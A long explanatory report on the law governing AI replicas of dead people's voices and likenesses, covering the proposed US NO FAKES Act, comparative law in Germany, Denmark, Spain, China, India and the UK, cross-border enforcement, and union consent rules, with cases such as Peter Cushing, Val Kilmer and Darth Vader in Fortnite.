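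A platform built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the original's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file, so families would not have to keep reporting the same file. This duty would cover only copies uploaded after the platform has processed a valid notice, so a complainant should list every existing copy in that notice. It may also miss altered copies, because the fingerprint must be precise enough to make a false match practically impossible. The platform chooses the method, and if it chooses a simple cryptographic hash, a user could avoid a match by trimming one second from the clip.

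If the uploader is anonymous, the family could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the account holder. The clerk would have to issue it if the request is in proper form. The family would have to swear that it will use the name only to protect rights under the act.

An uploader who thinks the removal was wrong could send a counter-notice, which Manatt describes as the most significant change in the 2026 bill. The uploader must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give a name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The uploader must also explain, under penalty of perjury, why the material is not a replica, is authorised or falls within an exclusion. The platform sends the complainant a copy and may restore the material after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect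 Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes restoration as automatic if no lawsuit follows, but the bill's text covers a platform that "opts to" restore, so a cautious platform could apparently leave lawful satire offline.

A false statement in either kind of notice could cost its sender $25,000, or the actual damages and legal costs if they are higher. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood, so a daughter who reports every unflattering video of her father without watching them would risk this penalty.

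The sums for an unauthorised replica depend on who is liable:

| Defendant | Statutory damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company, church, party or other organisation that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the rules but is still liable | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made no good-faith effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

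A claimant could instead recover actual damages plus the defendant's profits if these came to more. Because the lower sums are per work, someone who posts one fake speech would owe $5,000, half of what California allows, whether it drew forty views or four million. Platforms face much greater liability, which gives them a strong reason to remove material before investigating it.

Under the bill, a winning claimant would always recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the claimant had sued in bad faith. This is better for grieving families than California's rule, under which the loser pays either way, but worse for satirists, who could prove that their satire was lawful and still have to pay their own lawyers.

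### What would happen to state laws

The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but it would spare claims under state statutes or common law "in existence, as of January 2, 2025". Donaldson gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive. California's AB 1836 would also survive because it took effect on 1 January 2025, one day before the cutoff.

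New York is the difficult case because it widened its replica right for deceased performers in December 2025. The older, narrower right existed on the cut-off date and should survive. New York later extended the right to sound recordings and other audiovisual works and removed the deception requirement. An estate could argue that the statute existed in January 2025 and that its later amendments come with it. A defendant would answer that the estate's particular claim did not exist then. Rothman raised this problem six months before New York acted and concluded that the text did not clearly resolve it. The committee left the wording unchanged.

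The defendant's reading seems more natural, since a cut-off date would achieve little if states could avoid it by amending their laws. A singer's estate might lose little at first, because the federal right would cover the same album or film, but it would lose more if it missed a federal renewal. New York's right lasts for 40 years without proof of use, but the newer part of it might no longer be available. The estate could argue that a federal right no longer displaces state law once it has ended. Claims over ordinary advertising are safer, because the bill displaces only claims about expressive works, a term it does not define.

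The cut-off could matter more for leaders than for performers. If New York later extended its replica right to senators and clergy, the new claims would fall after the cut-off and would not cover films, speeches and sermons. The 2026 state bills to lengthen postmortem terms, which MultiState describes, could also be too late. States could still regulate election-related replicas, regardless of when they passed the law.

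Rothman argued that the cut-off favours states that legislated quickly over those that deliberated longer, and doubted that it was constitutional. By contrast, the technology trade group NetChoice wanted a uniform national standard and thought the bill left too many state laws in place, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### The dispute over free speech and the bill's progress

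The proposal began as a discussion draft in October 2023, and the versions introduced in 2024 and 2025 did not pass. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists senators and representatives from both parties who back the version of 20 May 2026. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for it. YouTube and TikTok also support it, and they have a reason to, since platforms that follow its notice rules would not owe damages.

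The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call reports that four senators nonetheless voiced concerns, mostly about speech: Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla. Lee feared that the bill might "inadvertently chill free speech". Chris Coons, the bill's chief sponsor, called it a "real compromise" and said every American should decide how others use his or her voice and likeness.

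The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged the committee not to advance the bill. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. His colleague Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, called it another layer of internet censorship. The notice rules give them good grounds for concern. A complainant can have a video removed with a signed form, but to contest the removal, the person who posted it needs a notary and must reveal a home address to someone who may be hostile. Many people who make anonymous jokes about a dead president will not contest a removal on those terms.

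The sponsors can fairly reply that the bill exempts satire and punishes careless complaints. That reply is reasonable for a parody that any viewer would recognise, and stronger for a fabricated confession passed off as real, but it does not address the openly labelled campaign video. The public would know that the dead president had not recorded it, and the message would be political, but the heirs could still demand its removal. Courts give political argument the strongest First Amendment protection, so the bill is most likely to fail in court over such videos, which are also the use for which politicians' families most need a new law. Congress could narrow the conflict by requiring proof of deception in political cases, but a family that objects to the endorsement itself would then have no claim against a labelled video.

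Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes him as acting alone, against fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's leading sponsors. A single senator can block a bill when its sponsors try to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, without a full debate and vote.

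The sponsors could still seek an ordinary vote or attach the text to a larger bill. In June, Blackburn's office said she was negotiating with the White House over a package of AI laws that would include NO FAKES. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill when the Senate committee voted. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version.

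## Bringing a claim outside the United States

Several countries outside the United States base these claims on the dead person's dignity or the feelings of surviving relatives, while most American states base them on property rights. The first approach helps the family of a bishop or a prime minister, because the family need not show that the voice could have earned money. It can disappoint a singer's family, because a claim based on dignity often leads to an order to stop using the voice rather than a payment.

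The Danish row in the table describes a draft, and the other rows describe existing law.

| Country | Who may sue | How long after death | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Heirs for commercial claims; close relatives or a person the deceased chose for dignity claims | Ten years for commercial claims; no fixed limit for dignity | Commercial use; serious attacks on dignity or life's work |
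| Denmark (2025 draft) | Successors | 50 years | Realistic digital imitations shared with the public |
| Spain | Anyone named in the will, then close relatives, then prosecutors | Relatives' lifetimes; 80 years for prosecutors and organisations | Honour, privacy, image and voice |
| China, any dead person | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | While such a relative is alive | Name, likeness, reputation, honour and privacy |
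| China, heroes and martyrs | Close relatives, or prosecutors if they do not sue | No limit | The same interests except privacy, where the public interest suffers |
| India | Probably nobody, apart from criminal defamation | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| United Kingdom | Executors, in limited cases | 20 years for false attribution | Words falsely credited to the dead person |

### Germany: ten years for money, longer for dignity

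The leading German case concerned Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose main character is a thinly disguised and unflattering version of Gustaf Gründgens, an actor who flourished under the Nazis and died in 1963. Gründgens's adopted son sued to stop a publisher from issuing the book. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, upheld a ban in 1968. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court split three to three, which left the ban in place.

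The Constitutional Court held that the right to develop one's personality ends at death, because only a living person can exercise it. The state's duty to protect human dignity continues, but the need for protection fades as memories of the dead person fade. Another publisher issued *Mephisto* in West Germany in 1981, and nobody stopped it. But protection can last for decades. In 1989, 33 years after the painter Emil Nolde died, the Federal Court of Justice still protected him against forged signatures on watercolours.

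German judges have said that dignity after death includes the standing a person earned through their life's work, which suits claims involving authority figures. The Constitutional Court has also treated false quotation as a particular wrong. In 1980 it sided with the novelist Heinrich Böll against a commentator who had misquoted him, reasoning that a false quotation makes a person a witness against himself. But Böll was alive, and relatives of the dead have to show a more serious injury than inaccuracy. A clone of a dead chancellor supporting a party he had fought all his life might meet that standard, but one praising his own party's current leader, as the Karunanidhi videos did, probably would not.

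The claim for money comes from a case about Marlene Dietrich, the film star and singer, who died in 1992. The producer of a musical about her life had licensed her name and picture for merchandise, including a special-edition car. Her daughter sued, and in 1999 the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial part of the personality right passes to heirs, who can claim damages. But heirs may use that right only in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes. This limit is useful if, for example, a preacher refused every endorsement he was offered. In a companion case about an advertisement that restaged a scene from *The Blue Angel*, the court held that a picture of a lookalike can count as a picture of Dietrich, so a synthetic face should count too.

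In 2006, in a case brought by the heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski, the court limited the commercial right to ten years after death. It took that limit from an older statute on pictures, which requires the consent of the spouse and children, or of the parents if there is no spouse or child. The statute doesn't list siblings, so anyone who wants a sibling to protect their image should appoint that sibling in writing.

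In Germany, a dead politician's family may get an injunction but no money. A court awarded the former chancellor Helmut Kohl €1 million in April 2017 over a book that published his private remarks to a ghostwriter. He died that June, before the judgment was final, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that his widow could not inherit the claim. Relatives can also ask prosecutors to act, because disparaging the memory of a dead person is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

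### Denmark: a bill that is not yet law

Nobody can base a claim on Denmark's deepfake law until parliament passes the bill and it takes effect, although many descriptions treat it as already in force. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), which reports the bill's introduction, is dated 8 October 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes the law can take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She also wants technology companies to remove unlawful deepfakes quickly.

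The government's 2025 draft would have put the new right in the Copyright Act and given it to everyone, not only performers. It would have barred anyone from sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's face, voice or other physical features with the public without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. Heirs will need to check whether the final text keeps that term and who may give consent for the dead.

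Under the draft, a bishop's successors could object to an invented sermon without proving that the bishop's voice had commercial value or that anyone was fooled. The draft exempted satire, parody and criticism of people in power or of society, unless the imitation was misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or important interests. A political party that used a dead prime minister as its spokesman would probably claim to be making social criticism. Its case would be weak, as would that of an American party that defended such a video as commentary under the NO FAKES Act.

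### Spain: prosecutors as the last claimants

Spain's 1982 law on honour, privacy and image gives the first right to sue to the person or organisation the deceased named in a will. If the deceased named nobody, any spouse, descendant, ascendant or sibling who was alive at the death can sue alone. A son who finds a replica of his father blasphemous can therefore sue without his siblings' agreement, which he might need in California.

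If there are no such relatives, public prosecutors can act on their own initiative or at the request of an interested person. Prosecutors have 80 years from the death to bring a claim, as does an organisation named in the will to do so. A childless cardinal, for example, could name his diocese in his will. If he did not, the diocese could ask a prosecutor to act.

Spanish law expressly covers the use of a person's name, voice or image for advertising and similar purposes. An invented confession could also injure the dead person's honour. Caricature and work of real historical or cultural interest are lawful, and the courts allow artists some freedom even when the subject still has admirers. In 2013 a Madrid judge rejected a claim by the foundation that honours the dictator Francisco Franco over a sculpture of him inside a soft-drink refrigerator. Nobody could have mistaken the sculpture for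 Franco, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a judge would treat a realistic synthetic speech.

In January 2026 the Spanish government approved a draft reform that explicitly mentions AI-made images and voices. It would also let people use their wills to forbid commercial use of their image or voice after death. That clause would have helped someone like Robin Williams, but a ban limited to commercial and similar uses might not stop a political party's campaign video. The 1982 law still applies unless parliament has since passed the reform.

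### Relatives and prosecutors in China

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over injury to the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If the person left no spouse or children and the parents are dead, other close relatives, including siblings and grandchildren, can sue. The article sets no fixed term, so protection lasts until the last of these relatives dies. Other articles forbid forging someone's likeness by technical means and extend the rules on likeness to voices.

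These provisions fit replicas well. In 2024, internet users "revived" several dead entertainers with AI, including the singer and actor Qiao Renliang. His father objected that nobody had asked the family and demanded that the video be taken down. A preacher's daughter could make the same complaint without having to show that her father's voice had commercial value.

A 2018 Chinese law gives heroes and martyrs additional protection. Prosecutors can sue over injury to their names, likenesses, reputation or honour if they have no relatives or the relatives choose not to sue. The prosecutor has to show harm to the public interest. In Hangzhou, prosecutors sued a company that called its paying customers "Lei Feng members", after a soldier whom the Communist Party has promoted as an example of selflessness since the 1960s. The court ordered the company to stop and apologise, and China's Supreme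 People's Court later published the case as a model.

Public enforcement removes two obstacles that defeat claims elsewhere, because the state pays for the case and can bring it even when a leader has no surviving relatives. It can also cover free political videos, which fall outside laws limited to commercial use. If Suharto had been a recognised Chinese martyr, a prosecutor could have sued over a video like Golkar's without asking his children.

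However, the same rules punish people who doubt official history. In 2016, before the special law existed, a Beijing court ordered the historian Hong Zhenkuai to apologise for articles questioning details of a celebrated wartime story in which five soldiers jumped from a cliff to avoid capture. Insulting or defaming heroes and martyrs has been a crime since 2021, punishable by up to three years in prison. That year, a court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months for posts questioning the official account of Chinese deaths in a border clash with India. The journalist Luo Changping received seven months in 2022 after mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War.

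Those three men had commented on the dead in their own names. None had made a replica or attributed false words to a dead person, so a law against false voices doesn't need to restrict what they did. The government also decides who counts as a hero. A prosecutor is unlikely to sue on behalf of the founder of a banned church, or over an invented speech in which a revolutionary hero repeats the party's current line.

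Spain's version is safer because prosecutors can act only when there is nobody closer to the dead person, and only for 80 years. A country that wanted a public claimant could reduce the danger further by limiting the claim to realistic replicas that people take for genuine, and by letting someone independent of the government bring it. The claimant would then have no power over a biography or an unkind joke, even if the family disliked it.

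### India: living stars win, dead leaders mostly lose

Indian courts have granted living film stars broad orders against AI imitations, but they have given the dead much less protection. Deepa Jayakumar tried to stop films and a web series about her aunt, the late chief minister J. Jayalalithaa. In 2021 the Madras High Court ruled that a person's privacy, reputation and personality rights end at death and that relatives cannot inherit them as they would land or goods.

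The actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in 2020, and his father sued in Delhi over a film based on his life and death. A judge refused to block the film in 2021. Another judge refused again in 2023, holding that Rajput's rights to privacy, publicity and personality ended when he died.

These two cases agree, and the conflict that lawyers often describe in Indian law on this question comes mainly from other decisions. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court upheld a temporary order that descendants of the Hindu saint Jalaram Bapa, who died in 1881, had sought against a film about him. The decision is an encouraging precedent for a religious figure's family, but a temporary order doesn't settle whether the right exists, and India's Supreme Court hasn't settled it either.

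The Jayalalithaa and Rajput films used actors and drew on public events. A family could argue that a cloned voice is different because it is presented as the person's own. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed. On the Madras court's reasoning, Jayakumar would have had little chance in a claim against the AIADMK, which cloned her aunt Jayalalithaa's voice in 2024. The party, which her aunt had led, also has its own claim to speak for her legacy.

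Unlike English libel law, Indian criminal law treats a statement about a dead person as defamation if it would have harmed the person's reputation in life and the speaker intends to hurt the feelings of family or other close relatives. A fabricated confession of bribery might qualify, but a flattering endorsement almost certainly would not, even if the dead person would have hated it.

### The United Kingdom and Peter Cushing's face

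The United Kingdom has no general image right for anyone, alive or dead. John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, says that performers have "no direct protections" against digital replicas, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). He adds that a deepfake of an actor's voice has probably infringed somebody's intellectual property, but the owner may be a film studio rather than the actor.

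Families therefore have to look for a claim in laws written for other purposes. CMS's *Personality rights in the UK* suggests trade marks and gives the example of David Beckham, who registered his name and signature for goods such as perfume and sunglasses. Registration would help a singer's estate act against unauthorised merchandise, but it would do little for a prime minister's family if a political party used the prime minister's voice for a speech, because the party would not be selling goods.

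Executors may find the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 more useful. It lets people object to being named as the author of something they did not write, and executors can enforce that right for 20 years after the person's death. The Conservative politician Alan Clark used it in 1998, while he was alive, against a newspaper that had published a spoof of his diaries. A video of a dead politician delivering an invented speech arguably credits him with the words. The executors would have to persuade a judge that it does, and a clear statement of who wrote the speech would probably defeat the claim.

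The best-known British dispute over a dead person's face concerns Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film and died in 1994. For *Rogue One* in 2016, the film-makers used digital effects to put Cushing's likeness on another actor, Guy Henry. Cushing's executors had given permission, but Tyburn Film Productions said they had no right to give it.

Tyburn relied on a letter that Cushing signed in 1993, when he was terminally ill and about to make a television film for the company. The letter allowed Tyburn to complete his performance with doubles, make-up or computer-generated imagery. Cushing promised that, if the film was never made, he would not let anyone else recreate him by those methods without Tyburn's consent. He also agreed to bind his executors. The film was never made, and Tyburn said it had spent about £250,000 on the project and had lost the chance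 to be first with a posthumous Cushing film.

Tyburn settled its contract claims against the two executors in 2022 and 2024, so no court decided whether Cushing's promise bound them. It also sued his former agent for inducing the breach. It sued the film companies for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit gained unfairly at the claimant's expense. Two lower-court judges thought this claim arguable enough to go to trial.

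In December 2025 the Court of Appeal disagreed and struck out the claim. Its judgment in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2025) explains that the only relevant rights Tyburn had were permission to recreate Cushing in its own film and a contractual power to block other recreations. The *Star Wars* companies had taken neither, and the rights they had used belonged to the estate, so nothing of value had passed to them from Tyburn. On 6 May 2026 the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal, which ended the claim against the film companies. The UK Supreme Court's *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another (Respondents) v Tyburn Film Productions* states that the application raised no arguable point of law of general public importance.

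The case does not create a postmortem image right. The Court of Appeal listed "image rights" among the property of Cushing's estate, but the parties were not arguing about whether such rights exist. The film companies' decision to ask the executors for permission doesn't prove that they exist either, since a careful studio may pay for permission to avoid a dispute.

The case is a warning for organisations that look after a leader's legacy. Suppose a dying politician promises her party that nobody else will recreate her, and her executors later license a replica to a film-maker. The party might have a claim against the executors for breaking the promise. It probably could not use Tyburn's theory to make the film-maker hand over the profits, although a film-maker who knew of the promise might face a claim for inducing the breach.

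### What British ministers and actors have proposed

In March 2026 the UK government published a report on copyright and AI and promised to consult on replicas. One option was a new "digital replica or personality right", according to the law firm Wiggin. Ministers had planned to start the consultation in the summer but had not done so by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, asked for a date (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Inquisitr reported that at the end of November the culture department still said the consultation would begin before the end of the year.

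Some of the pressure for a new law comes from actors. The performers' union Equity organised the open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, that Kate Winslet and others signed. Bryant (2026) reports in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* that it had more than 6,000 signatures by 30 November. The letter, which appears in full in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, calls for rights over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness for everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public".

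The letter does not mention the dead. Under Equity's plan, as Inquisitr describes it, professional performers would have a property right they could license, while everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. This difference could matter when someone dies, because property normally passes to heirs but a personal right to object may end with the person. If Parliament adopted the plan without addressing death, actors' estates might have a claim while politicians' families had none, much as in New York.

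Another proposal, from the MP Chi Onwurah, would ban "digital twins" of people, including deepfakes, made without their explicit consent. But in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah gives "deceased individuals" as an example of a possible exemption. Her bill uses a procedure that lets a backbencher raise a subject in a short speech, and such bills rarely become law. Even so, it is a sign that British families cannot assume a new personality right would cover their dead relatives.

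### A maker, a platform and an audience in different countries

Suppose someone in India clones the voice of a dead German chancellor and posts an invented speech on an American platform, and the speech spreads in Germany and Austria. The chancellor's daughter has a plausible claim in Germany but may have none in India, and a German court's judgment will not by itself remove the speech from a server in California.

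A claimant first has to find out which country's law applies. American courts applied English law to a claim by Princess Diana's estate, but German courts applied German law in a case about Marlene Dietrich, an American citizen who had died in Paris. An estate can therefore win in one country and lose in another over the same picture. The European Union has common rules for deciding which country's law governs most civil wrongs, but they exclude privacy and personality rights, so each member state uses its own rules for those.

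Choosing a court is also difficult. The EU's highest court held in 2011 that someone whose personality rights are violated online can sue an EU-based publisher for the whole harm, either where the publisher is based or where the victim has their "centre of interests". Courts in other member states can award damages only for harm in their own territory. The EU court added in 2017 that only a court able to deal with the whole harm can order the content removed. These rulings assume a living claimant. A dead chancellor's centre of interests might be the country he governed, his last home or the place where his daughter lives now.

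Even a court order that applies worldwide may not be enforced in every country. In 2019, in a case about insults to the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the EU court ruled that national courts could order Facebook to remove unlawful posts worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. American courts need not enforce such orders. When Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's web pages from its search results everywhere, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of that order in the United States.

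The SPEECH Act, a 2010 American statute, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. The statute's definition of defamation includes claims that speech put someone in a false light, so it could easily cover a German ruling about an invented speech. American law usually doesn't allow such claims on behalf of the dead, so the daughter would struggle to enforce the ruling.

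If a replica reuses part of a real recording and the family owns the copyright, a copyright claim may be the easiest to bring in another country. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* notes that works by British nationals and residents automatically receive copyright protection in other treaty countries, under each country's own law. No comparable treaty automatically protects a dead person's voice abroad. For British cases, a specialist court has a small-claims track for disputes worth up to £10,000.

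A family may also want to sue the company behind the cloning tool, but copying recordings in another country may not break the law where the family lives. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, an English judge found that Stability AI's image model contained no copies of the pictures used to train it. The judge also held that a company does not import a model into Britain if people there only use it remotely. Getty's appeal was pending when the government published its report. A German court, by contrast, found that an OpenAI model had retained song lyrics, so courts in the two countries could rule differently on a voice model.

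The daughter's most realistic first step is to seek a German court order requiring a company in the platform's group that does business in Europe to block the speech in Germany. That would protect her father's reputation where most people remember him. It would not identify the maker in India, and anyone elsewhere could still repost the video.

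## Getting valid consent from estates and performers' unions

Anyone who wants to use a dead person's voice lawfully may need several permissions. The right holder has to agree to the replica, and so does the owner of any fictional character it plays. If the maker copies a protected film or recording, its copyright owner has to agree too. A maker who has signed a union contract must also follow its rules on consent and pay. The dead person may also have made a promise to someone else, as Peter Cushing did to Tyburn.

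The most detailed rules on these permissions are in contracts negotiated by SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors, broadcasters and recording artists. They are also a useful starting point for a church or a politician's family drafting its own licence.

### Who signs for a dead performer

Under the commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) agreed with the advertising industry, an advertiser needs consent from the dead performer's "authorized representative". The contract's examples are the estate, an heir or beneficiary, and a licensing company that holds the rights. A single heir's signature might satisfy the union contract without meeting the majority rule in California or New York, so it is safer for an advertiser to ask for the will or probate papers, any later assignment, and signatures from enough of the heirs.

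Arndt (2026) points out in *Digital Resurrection* that older actors' contracts covered the reuse of recorded performances but rarely addressed new performances made from those recordings. Studios can argue that owning the footage or holding a broad licence allows some digital manipulation, and estates may find no clause that lets them refuse. In California, this omission should now favour the estate, because AB 1836 requires consent for a replica and a contract that never mentions replicas is weak evidence of consent.

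### When the union consents instead

The 2023 film and television contract and the 2025 commercials contract let the union consent for a dead performer if the producer cannot find anyone else to do so. The 2025 video game agreement also names the union as an alternative to the estate, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) explains that the union based this rule on its existing rules for reusing film clips. The union argues that without it, little would stop a producer from using an actor's likeness when the family could not be traced. It promises to make sure that the producer has "exhausted all reasonable avenues" before the union acts. It also advises estates to file their details with a state register such as California's, where a producer is likely to look, and expects to set up a system for members to leave instructions.

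There is a reasonable case for letting the union consent when a producer cannot find a dead performer's heir, but that consent probably settles only the producer's duties under the union contract. If a missing daughter holds the postmortem right and reappears after the film's release, she could still have a claim under state law. A producer who relies on the union's consent should keep a record of the search and set aside a fee for her.

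### Whether consent given in life binds the heirs

Under all three agreements, a performer's consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. The commercials contract also lets the performer and producer agree on a limit later. Heirs cannot cancel a valid consent just because they dislike the project, so a performer who wants them to decide has to put that in writing.

Consent given in life is usually narrow, however. Under the film contract, a producer cannot get blanket permission for future projects. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* describes one exception, for a planned group of films such as a trilogy. When first hired, an actor can consent to replicas in all the films if the contract identifies them and describes the use in each. Normally the actor must also be employed on the later films, but that condition does not apply if the actor dies before those films begin.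 If an actor died after the first film of a trilogy, the heirs might therefore be unable to stop a replica from appearing in the other two.

An example in the SAG-AFTRA commercials contract shows how much a short description can cover. An actor agrees that a replica may show her character floating, to represent the lightness of a yogurt, and then dies. The advertiser can make a new commercial in which she rides a magic carpet, because that falls within the description, but it needs her representative's consent for one in which she meditates on a mountain. In both cases, the new commercial must be for the same advertiser and product line, and production must start while the advertiser still has the right to run the original. That right normally lasts 24 months.

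### What the estate is paid

Minimum pay depends partly on where the replica came from. The film and video game agreements have a separate category for "independently created" replicas. In film, a replica belongs in this category if it was not made for a picture that employed the performer and is used in a picture on which the performer did not work. A replica of a long-dead star in a new film would normally qualify.

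| Agreement | Minimum pay for a performance by a replica |
|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | Day rate if the replica came from the performer's work on a production; no minimum if independently created |
| Film and television, 2026 | Day rate for independently created replicas as well, with residuals where a living performer would earn them |
| Video games, 2025 | Payment by the line for voices, at about ten words a line; no minimum if independently created |
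| Commercials, 2025 | One and a half session fees for each commercial, plus the usual fees for keeping it available and running it |

The day rate is the union minimum for an actor hired by the day, and residuals are further payments when a production is reused. The 2026 terms come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which lists no change to the 2023 rule on consent for dead performers, so that rule presumably continues. Members have since ratified the agreement with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily, and it runs until 30 June 2030. The video game terms come from Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* and Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

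These are minimum rates, and a famous actor's estate would expect to negotiate much higher ones. The new film minimum matters most to a little-known actor's family, which could previously refuse consent but had no guaranteed rate.

### Describing the use and approving the script

All three agreements require a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the replica. SAG-AFTRA says in its bulletin on consent that the word "reasonably" does not permit vague descriptions. Under the commercials contract's more practical standard, the description should tell performers about as much as they would learn at casting or audition, when they may see a script or storyboard.

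For commercials, the performer consents in a separate signed document or in a standard rider to the employment contract. The union and the advertisers' committee meant to draft the rider together, but it was not ready when the contract began, according to Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*. The description in the consent must specifically mention any nudity, anything that could offend a reasonable person, and any change to physical traits, which includes a different accent but not an echo effect.

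None of these provisions gives an estate the right to approve the final script. This may not matter much for a yogurt advertisement, but for a preacher, a description such as "delivers a message of hope" could cover almost any sermon. Heirs who care about the words should attach the full script to the licence and require a new signature for every change. They should also reserve the right to approve the finished recording, because tone and editing can alter the meaning of an approved sentence.

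The 2023 film contract let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without consent. The 2026 agreement requires consent, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. For earlier productions, an estate that wants to check translations has to negotiate for that right.

A licence should also cover how the cloning software is used, because it can produce words that nobody has approved. The commercials contract uses "digital replica" to mean the computer program that generates new performances, rather than the resulting clip. The advertiser has to restrict access to the program and protect it from copying. When its right to keep the program ends, it must delete every copy and confirm the deletion in writing within 90 days, but it can keep the finished commercials. A family licensing a dead politician's voice for one museum exhibit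 would benefit from the same terms.

### What happens after a breach

If a signatory employer breaks these rules, the union can bring a grievance, which may go to arbitration. Under the SAG-AFTRA commercials contract, a claim must be in writing and identify the provision the producer allegedly broke. The union can demand to see the relevant production records and contracts. Claims over unpaid use generally expire six months after the advertiser's right to run the commercial ends, while most other claims expire after four years. An estate that finds an unauthorised commercial should therefore contact the union promptly.

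The contract sets daily penalties for late payment but no fixed sum for using a replica without consent, so an arbitrator would have to decide the damages for that breach. The estate may also have a separate claim under state law.

Selling a replica to another company does not remove the need for consent. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) says the union would pursue a buyer who used a replica without permission, even if the original producer had gone bankrupt. Under the 2026 film agreement, the seller remains responsible for compliance after a transfer unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules in writing, including arbitration.

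### Val Kilmer's last role

The actor Val Kilmer accepted a part in *As Deep as the Grave* but died in April 2025 without playing it. The film-makers used generative AI to recreate his face and voice at several stages of his character's life. He reportedly appears for more than an hour. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026) reports that his estate consented and was paid, and that the film-makers say they followed the applicable AI rules.

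Kilmer's family says he would have wanted to be in the film, and few estates have evidence this good for such a claim. He had agreed to play the part and had authorised an AI reconstruction of his voice, though neither fact proves that he would have accepted an hour of acting by a replica. If the 2023 film contract applied and he had done no work on the production, the replica would count as independently created, and the estate would have had to negotiate its fee without a guaranteed minimum.

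### Darth Vader in Fortnite

James Earl Jones, the original voice of Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, died in September 2024. Two years earlier, he had agreed to let Lucasfilm recreate his Vader voice from old recordings. In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI Vader to its video game *Fortnite*, where it answered players' questions in a clone of Jones's voice. His family publicly supported the project and said he had wanted fans to keep enjoying the character.

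Within days, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against an Epic subsidiary, Llama Productions, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles collective bargaining disputes. The union accepted that estates may license a performer's voice, but objected that the company had replaced the work of living actors, some of whom had imitated Vader in earlier games, without notifying the union or bargaining over the terms. The estate's consent could not resolve that objection because the estate had no authority to negotiate for those actors.

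Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic had to correct it. The family could not have approved those lines in advance because the software composed them during the game. The video game agreement, which union members ratified that July, requires employers to disclose whether a replica will speak in real time and whether it will have to deal with profanity or racial slurs. Slator adds that once a game uses a replica for real-time speech, a strike does not entitle the performer to revoke consent.

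An estate can reduce the risk by testing the system before release, listing forbidden subjects and reserving the power to have it switched off. However, it would still be approving limits instead of a script. That may be acceptable for a film villain, but less so for a dead bishop answering questions about doctrine, because the software would generate answers the estate hadn't approved.

### When nobody asked the estate

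In January 2024 the comedy podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special in an imitation of the voice of George Carlin, a comedian who had died in 2008. The special opened with a disclaimer that the voice was not Carlin's. His estate sued in California over his publicity rights and copyrights. A spokeswoman for one of the podcast's hosts then said the other host, Chad Kultgen, had written the material himself.

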